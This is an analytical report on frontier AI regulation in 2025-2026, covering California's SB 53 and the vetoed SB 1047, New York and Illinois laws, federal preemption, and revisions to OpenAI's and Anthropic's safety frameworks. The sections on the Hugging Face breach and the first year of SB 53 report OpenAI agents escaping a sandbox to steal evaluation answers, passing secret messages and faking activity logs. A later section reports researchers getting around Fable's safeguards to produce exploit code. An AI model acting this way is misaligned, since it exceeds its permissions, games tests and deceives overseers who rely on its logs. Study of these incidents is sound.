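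California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the developer sets and tests thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies, how it decides whether to deploy a model, and how it protects the model's weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear.

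The law sets no level of danger itself, and it doesn't tell a developer what to do when a model reaches one. Its effect therefore depends on what the company has written. In these imaginary cases, a company finds that a model has crossed its threshold before the safeguards are ready:

| What the framework promises | What the company does | Likely breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Not to release the model | Releases it | Yes |
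| To consider a delay | Considers one, then releases the model | No |
| Not to release the model | Changes the promise to "consider a delay", publishes its reasons, does so, then releases the model | Probably not |

Under this kind of law, a precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one, so lawyers have a reason to make frameworks vaguer.

Legislators tried to write a mandatory halt into law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the final version of the law dropped it. No American statute now specifies a dangerous ability at which a developer must stop. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power to withdraw a model, which applies only if the regulator decides to use it.

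Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the document that California enforces. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. California therefore probably can't fine the company for breaking promises that appear only in that policy, including those about delays.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their promises

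Under OpenAI's first policy, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced this rule with two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported.

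Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version wasn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. It needed a response sixteen months later, in August 2026, when it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Another unreleased model had recently escaped and broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and began to rewrite the framework. OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. It now monitors all reinforcement learning on its most capable models,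 which adds about 20% to the computation they need.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

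Astra is good evidence that a threshold can affect what a company does, since OpenAI stopped work it would otherwise have continued. It is weaker evidence that a company will hold itself to a fixed standard, because OpenAI was rewriting the rules while deciding which safeguards were enough.

Anthropic loosened its policy in small steps before making a large change. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But early signs of self-replication would lead to further testing instead of automatically requiring level 3 safeguards, and the maximum time allowed between full rounds of tests rose from three months to six. Anthropic admitted at the time that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a promise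 to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders.

The large change came in version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) published on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists the safeguards that it thinks the whole industry needs, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This reverses its position in 2023, when it refused to use rivals' models as an excuse for its own.

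The argument depends on how other developers respond to a pause, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five developers each create an independent 1% risk of catastrophe in a year, for a total risk of 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3.9%. The pause would be useless only if it made the other four more dangerous, perhaps because customers and money moved to less careful companies. An increase from 1% to 1.25% for each of them would cancel the benefit. That is possible, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

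In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes such conditional rules as useful for coordination, but says they also relax commitments when they let a company lower its safeguards because a rival has none. Mengesha proposes that companies file their "if-then" plans in a public registry, possibly with a bond they would lose if they failed to act. The voluntary policies have no such penalty for breaking a promise.

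In place of the unconditional promise, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. In October 2026, it met one of these goals almost three months early by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who had helped ARC Evals word its 2023 proposal, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people had easily got the impression it was binding itself. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close outside observers thought Anthropic had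 broken its commitments. Karnofsky is right about the text, but the promise mattered most when it became hard to keep, and outsiders can't rely much on a promise the company can revise at that point.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, but its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The short delay evidently didn't worry investors, though a longer one might.

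Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants legislation that includes "speed limits" to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Such a law would apply something like Anthropic's threshold for automated research to all developers, which would answer the company's objection to stopping alone.

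### What graders found in the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, all at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is responsible. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

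The "peer ceiling" is the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20% and 80%, each would average 50%, but the ceiling would be 80%. The actual ceiling was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it just by copying the best framework on each criterion.

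| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Seven scored zero for internal audits. The governance gap is the hardest to excuse, because appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough.

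The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop theirs. Stelling and colleagues also graded what companies had written rather than what they did, and checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. Their first version appeared in December 2025, so Anthropic earned its top score before it withdrew its unconditional promise. They list several other assessments, including the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators to cover company safety practices more broadly.

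### Did the policies displace stronger rules?

Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had opposed responsible scaling policies from the start. In October 2023 he called them "risk management done wrong" in an essay now collected under LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*. He objected that they didn't define an acceptable level of risk and could make a dangerous situation look under control. Critics also feared that governments would accept company policies instead of regulating, or that people would treat a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate one. The worry was common enough that ARC Evals edited its proposal that month to clarify that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation.

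Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued the opposite in *RSPs are pauses done right*, saying that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while responsible scaling was concrete and a necessary first step. ARC Evals likewise expected companies to discover which tests and safeguards worked, so that regulators could later build on their experience.

This prediction was largely correct. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The claim is convincing for the state laws, which require the kind of document leading companies already published. It fits the EU's code of practice better than the Act, because negotiators agreed on the Act's main terms in early December 2023, when Anthropic's policy was less than three months old.

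It is harder to show that company policies displaced a stronger law. They may have contributed to the failure of SB 1047, but the bill may also have failed simply because of opposition to binding rules. In that case, California might have passed no law at all without the company frameworks. The policies more likely made a modest law possible than prevented a strict one. Critics have a stronger argument about the effects of SB 53, which gives companies no reason to make their promises stricter and some reason to weaken them.

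The phrase "responsible scaling" remains in the title of Anthropic's policy but has almost disappeared from government texts, which now use "frameworks". The pledges to set thresholds, test for them and publish the results have survived as legal duties. The thresholds were meant to trigger a halt, but whether to halt is again mostly up to the companies. Even the duty to follow a framework carries only modest penalties in California, where the largest fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer covered by that duty.

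## State statutes: from California's vetoed SB 1047 to the laws of 2025 and 2026

SB 53, which requires frontier AI frameworks, was California's second attempt to regulate the most powerful models. The first, SB 1047, would have made developers hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, while President Trump and members of Congress looked for ways to override them. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company without triggering SB 53's reporting duty, and by November Newsom's administration was recommending some of the measures he had vetoed.

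### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a model above the bill's thresholds, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

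The bill also required yearly audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, writes in *California’s SB 53* that fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $500 million, the maximum fines would be $50 million and $150 million.

Critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a threat to open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener partly met this objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control.

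He made larger concessions in August 2024, several of them at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and removed the threat of perjury charges for developers who lied about their safety plans. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause one. The Attorney General would have less power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

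The state Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill by about three to one, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several prominent Democrats. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026).

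### The veto and the expert report

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

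Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models can't have been decisive, because he later signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models. His complaint about strict standards better distinguishes the two bills, since SB 53 sets hardly any.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. The draft's reviewers included people who had shaped the original proposals, among them Bengio, Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 white paper on frontier AI.

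Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against any bill in their report. They described an AI industry that kept important information secret. They recommended a policy of "trust but verify", under which companies would publish more about their models and safety practices, and outsiders would check what they published. They also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm that models cause after release.

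It also undercut part of Newsom's veto message. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the experts thought training compute might be the most attractive way to decide which models to regulate. They warned against relying on developer characteristics, such as number of employees, because this could miss important companies. Legislators used training compute but went against that warning by adding a revenue test.

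### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the expert report, he expanded it to require safety disclosures from the largest companies, citing the report's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). His office also said the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law, putting competitors on an equal footing. The Assembly passed it in September by 45 votes to 7 (California Legislature, 2025).

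| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | In place before training | Published by large developers, who must follow it | Kept, but without the duties before training |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No duty | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors | Dropped |
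| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Protected employees and contractors generally | Mainly protects employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Cloud companies | Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | No duty | Dropped |
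| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | Kept |
| Reports on new models | Much less detailed | Intended uses, risk assessments and the role of outside testers | Strengthened |

The provisions SB 53 kept from SB 1047 are mostly disclosure requirements, while those it dropped mostly regulated developers' conduct. The expert report only partly explains this, because it recommended independent checks as well as disclosure. SB 53 requires no audits and gives outside researchers no legal protection for testing models, so it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose.

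Lobbying probably accounts for some of the difference. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry had pressed legislators to weaken the bill. His later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), shows how late amendments reduced the number of employees the law protects. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident may get no protection if assessing risks isn't part of the job. This is a serious weakness because the law relies on insiders to reveal broken promises.

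### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still a narrow bill. The RAISE bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that it be rewritten. CalMatters (2025) cites a report by City & State New York that the changes were meant "largely to align with California’s language".

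The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* shows that some changes made the law stricter. The legislature's version covered a harm only if, among other conditions, it was a probable consequence of what the developer did and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it. The final version uses California's broader definition of catastrophic risk. It also adds reporting requirements for new models and a state registration requirement for large developers.

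Illinois started from the same template in SB 315 but restored the outside audits that California had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the results. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, but a company with a vague framework could pass the audit and still have a dangerous model.

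| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with extra duties for large developers |
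| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three laws have nearly identical definitions of frontier models, large developers and catastrophic risk. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck found that even their instructions for writing a framework are nearly the same. The instructions cover how a developer "approaches" ten subjects in California and "handles" them in New York, wording so similar that it was undoubtedly borrowed.

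Several people had urged states to coordinate. Bommasani and colleagues called harmonization critical to reducing the burden on developers, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and Hochul wanted a common standard. Companies preferred one set of definitions to fifty. Similar laws are also easier to defend politically against the charge that state laws form a confusing patchwork.

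The state laws may still be vulnerable in court under the "dormant Commerce Clause". This doctrine, which judges have derived from the US Constitution, bars states from placing excessive burdens on trade between states. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's law is more likely than California's to survive such a challenge, because it explicitly covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

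### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate considered a version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband. A compromise to shorten the ban collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. If the ban had become law, it could have stopped SB 53 before it passed.

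Trump tried again to curb state AI laws in December with an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told agencies to restrict some federal funding for states with laws the administration considers excessive. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration must win in court or get Congress to pass a statute.

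| Date | Federal proposal or order | What it would do to state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Challenge laws in court and withhold some funding | State frontier laws still stand |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Override laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
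| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Set uniform national standards | Introduced in the House, not enacted |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override state laws, with a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block models | Not enacted |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the work on the Great American AI Act. Their draft would move the main duties of the three state laws into federal law but leave enforcement to state attorneys general. Roll Call reported that violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, so a company that broke a rule for 30 days could face a $30 million fine, far more than California's maximum for a single violation. States could still regulate how people use AI, but not how companies develop it.

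Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned a "floor" of state rules into a "ceiling". His group had already started advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier models, with Trahan among its co-sponsors. It includes independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

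Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one set of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute article, Londono (2026) wrote that experience with other digital technologies had shown a patchwork of rules to be costly, confusing and self-defeating. This argument is stronger against conflicting state laws on chatbots or privacy than against the frontier laws, because a developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting everything within the shortest one, and can use largely the same framework in each state.

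The states have also provided for a federal standard. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can let companies comply with a similar or stricter federal rule instead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois requires the federal rule to include audits as strict as its own. Congress therefore doesn't need to override the states to spare companies duplicate paperwork. Preemption would matter more for future laws, which is the basis of Carson's objection.

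In late September 2026, Congress seemed unlikely to act before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The elections may have made a federal standard more likely, but in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) doesn't expect them to end the patchwork of state laws. Many members of the new Congress want strict rules, which Trump could veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for a light compromise.

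### The first year of SB 53

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability, with their usual safeguards switched off, when the models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the evaluation. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a hearing paper from the state Assembly's privacy committee, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions in four days. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

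SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Reportable incident | Did the attack on Hugging Face qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | No, control was lost but nobody was hurt |
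| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguably |

KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. In late August, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Those findings make the fourth category more plausible than it may have seemed at the hearing. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

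The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic and Meta then revealed similar incidents, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows a need for better information-sharing rules. Even a report to the state would not necessarily have informed the public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The emergency office is required to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

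It is also hard to tell whether companies are obeying the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Officials can easily check whether a framework exists, but they need information from inside the company to find out whether anyone follows it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, calls SB 53 a critical first step. It also says California needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that can improve itself without human help. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 expert report, and its co-author Cuéllar co-led that report, so this is an insider assessment. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Because they had an interest in showing that their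 approach was succeeding, their admission that incident reporting needs work is more persuasive.

### Whether disclosure was the right place to start

The case for disclosure starts from how little legislators knew. Detailed safety rules in 2025 might have locked in poor tests and safeguards, but doing nothing would have left the public exposed. *Trust but Verify* calls this an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53 as a way out, because companies have to produce information that can support better rules later. The law also stops a company from quietly abandoning its published framework. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a sympathetic explanation on LessWrong, calls the law "a pretty great step" and expresses hope that later laws will build on it.

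Critics doubt that companies will produce the right information unless someone checks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Others think the law covers too few harms. CalMatters lists disinformation, environmental damage, discrimination, and government systems that wrongly accuse people of fraud as omissions.

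The Hugging Face attack supports the first criticism most directly. It gave the state the kind of evidence about loss of control that a disclosure law should collect, yet officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. California could fix this without reviving SB 1047 by requiring developers to report any escape in which a model gains access to another organisation's systems, even if no one is hurt.

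Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill probably would have required a report, if the models were large enough to be covered. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. It is much less certain whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Audits would have begun in 2026, but OpenAI had underestimated the model, and an auditor relying on the company's tests might have done the same.

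### The return of the vetoed ideas

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop stronger safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois had called on AI companies to establish a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

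Newsom had also signed two laws on auditing that year, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, whose findings a court can consider if someone later sues the audited company. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029.

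The recommendations of 18 November go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have given the state a general power to order a shutdown.

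The laws in force in December 2026 preserve only part of SB 1047's function. The bill was meant to make developers prevent catastrophes and to stop them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The state laws mainly require developers to explain how they try to prevent catastrophes, although Illinois will also require checks. Because they are statutes, these laws still have more legal force than any federal AI safety text since 2023. The November recommendations have no legal force yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether California gets the powers he now recommends.

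## Licensing of frontier developers: proposed in 2023, rejected, and partly back in 2026

A licensing system would require large developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed one to Congress in May 2023, and two senators included the idea in a legislative framework that September. No federal law, presidential order or summit declaration adopted it, and the state laws of 2025 and 2026 require large developers to publish safety documents but not to get permission. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own. Critics call this de facto licensing.

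### What a licence would do

A licence requirement makes an activity illegal until officials approve it, whereas fines and lawsuits punish a company after it breaks a rule. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that a model meets the standard. Officials can then stop its release without having to show that it is dangerous.

In their 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues described two stages at which a government could require a licence:

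| Licence required for | What a developer might have to show | Comparable rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Protection against theft, a risk assessment, a register of safety incidents | Experimental aircraft; laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Wide release | Compliance with safety standards | Medicines | Too late if someone has already stolen or misused the model |

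Licensing at release is more familiar, since drug companies can't sell a medicine until it has been properly tested. The white paper argues for licensing training as well, because a model can do harm before its release. Thieves might steal it, and developers often use new models internally or give them to paid testers first. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate in the United States for a similar reason, since a test flight can kill people.

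A government could license each model, as it does with medicines, or the company, as it does with banks. Licensing companies would take less work, but a company with a good record could still build a dangerous model.

### The proposals of 2023

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, with tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, called for a safety review like the one for medicines. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed and asked for rules on risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

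Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, wanted licensing partly to keep powerful models from being "freely shared around the world". The public seemed receptive. Anderljung and colleagues cite two American polls on whether a regulator should approve certain AI systems in advance. Support was 52% in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023.

The white paper was more cautious about licensing than Altman, presenting it as one option alongside voluntary certification and a regulator with the power to punish violations. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, and only if other rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

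Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had questioned Altman. Their September 2023 framework went further than the white paper. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example, so they meant to cover models already on the market. The requirement would also cover AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, most of which fell outside the white paper's definition of frontier AI. To keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit developers, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

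### Why governments did not adopt licensing

The framework was a short outline, and Congress never turned it into law. Without a statute, presidents had little authority to require licences. Just Security made this point about Trump's 2026 order, and it applied equally to Biden's. Summit declarations aren't binding, so they couldn't create a licence either. Congress could have supplied the authority, but opponents gave it several reasons not to.

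One objection was that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai who had given feedback on the white paper, argued in July 2023 that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations able to comply. Altman's support for licensing made this easy to believe. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller organisations, and a high threshold would exempt most start-ups. But the threshold would do less to protect competition among the largest companies, because the firms most likely to challenge OpenAI or Google are those about to cross it.

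Openly available models were harder to regulate because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so a regulator could not effectively reverse a decision to license one. Matheny saw this as a reason to license models, but for open-source developers it meant that a cautious regulator might never approve their work. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing would fail to contain dangerous models because the cost of training them was falling. They wanted governments to strengthen defences against misuse instead. Anderljung and colleagues also supported such defences, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but as a complement to regulation. If licensing delayed the spread of a dangerous model by two years, it would at least give people time to build these defences.

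Critics also doubted that regulators could tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded much of this in their white paper. They wrote that good evaluation methods didn't yet exist, and that a regulator with too little expertise might come to depend on the companies it supervised. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and the regulator's tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. The regulator would refuse licences to 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 harmless ones, so about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes, and it would still approve one dangerous model. Supporters can reply that one catastrophe may do more harm than ten delayed products. Anderljung and colleagues proposed investing in standards and tests first, which in effect postponed licensing.

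### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix software flaws. A week earlier Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to their models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch and received its approval.

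Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model unless it obtained a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

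American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. He appears to have used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first making a general rule. The department had sent Nvidia such letters about its products, but had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Specialists told Reuters that the legal basis was doubtful, because people use AI models remotely and export rules don't control remote access.

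Lutnick acted after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the controls withheld only what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the letter didn't give enough detail about the government's concern for outsiders to check it.

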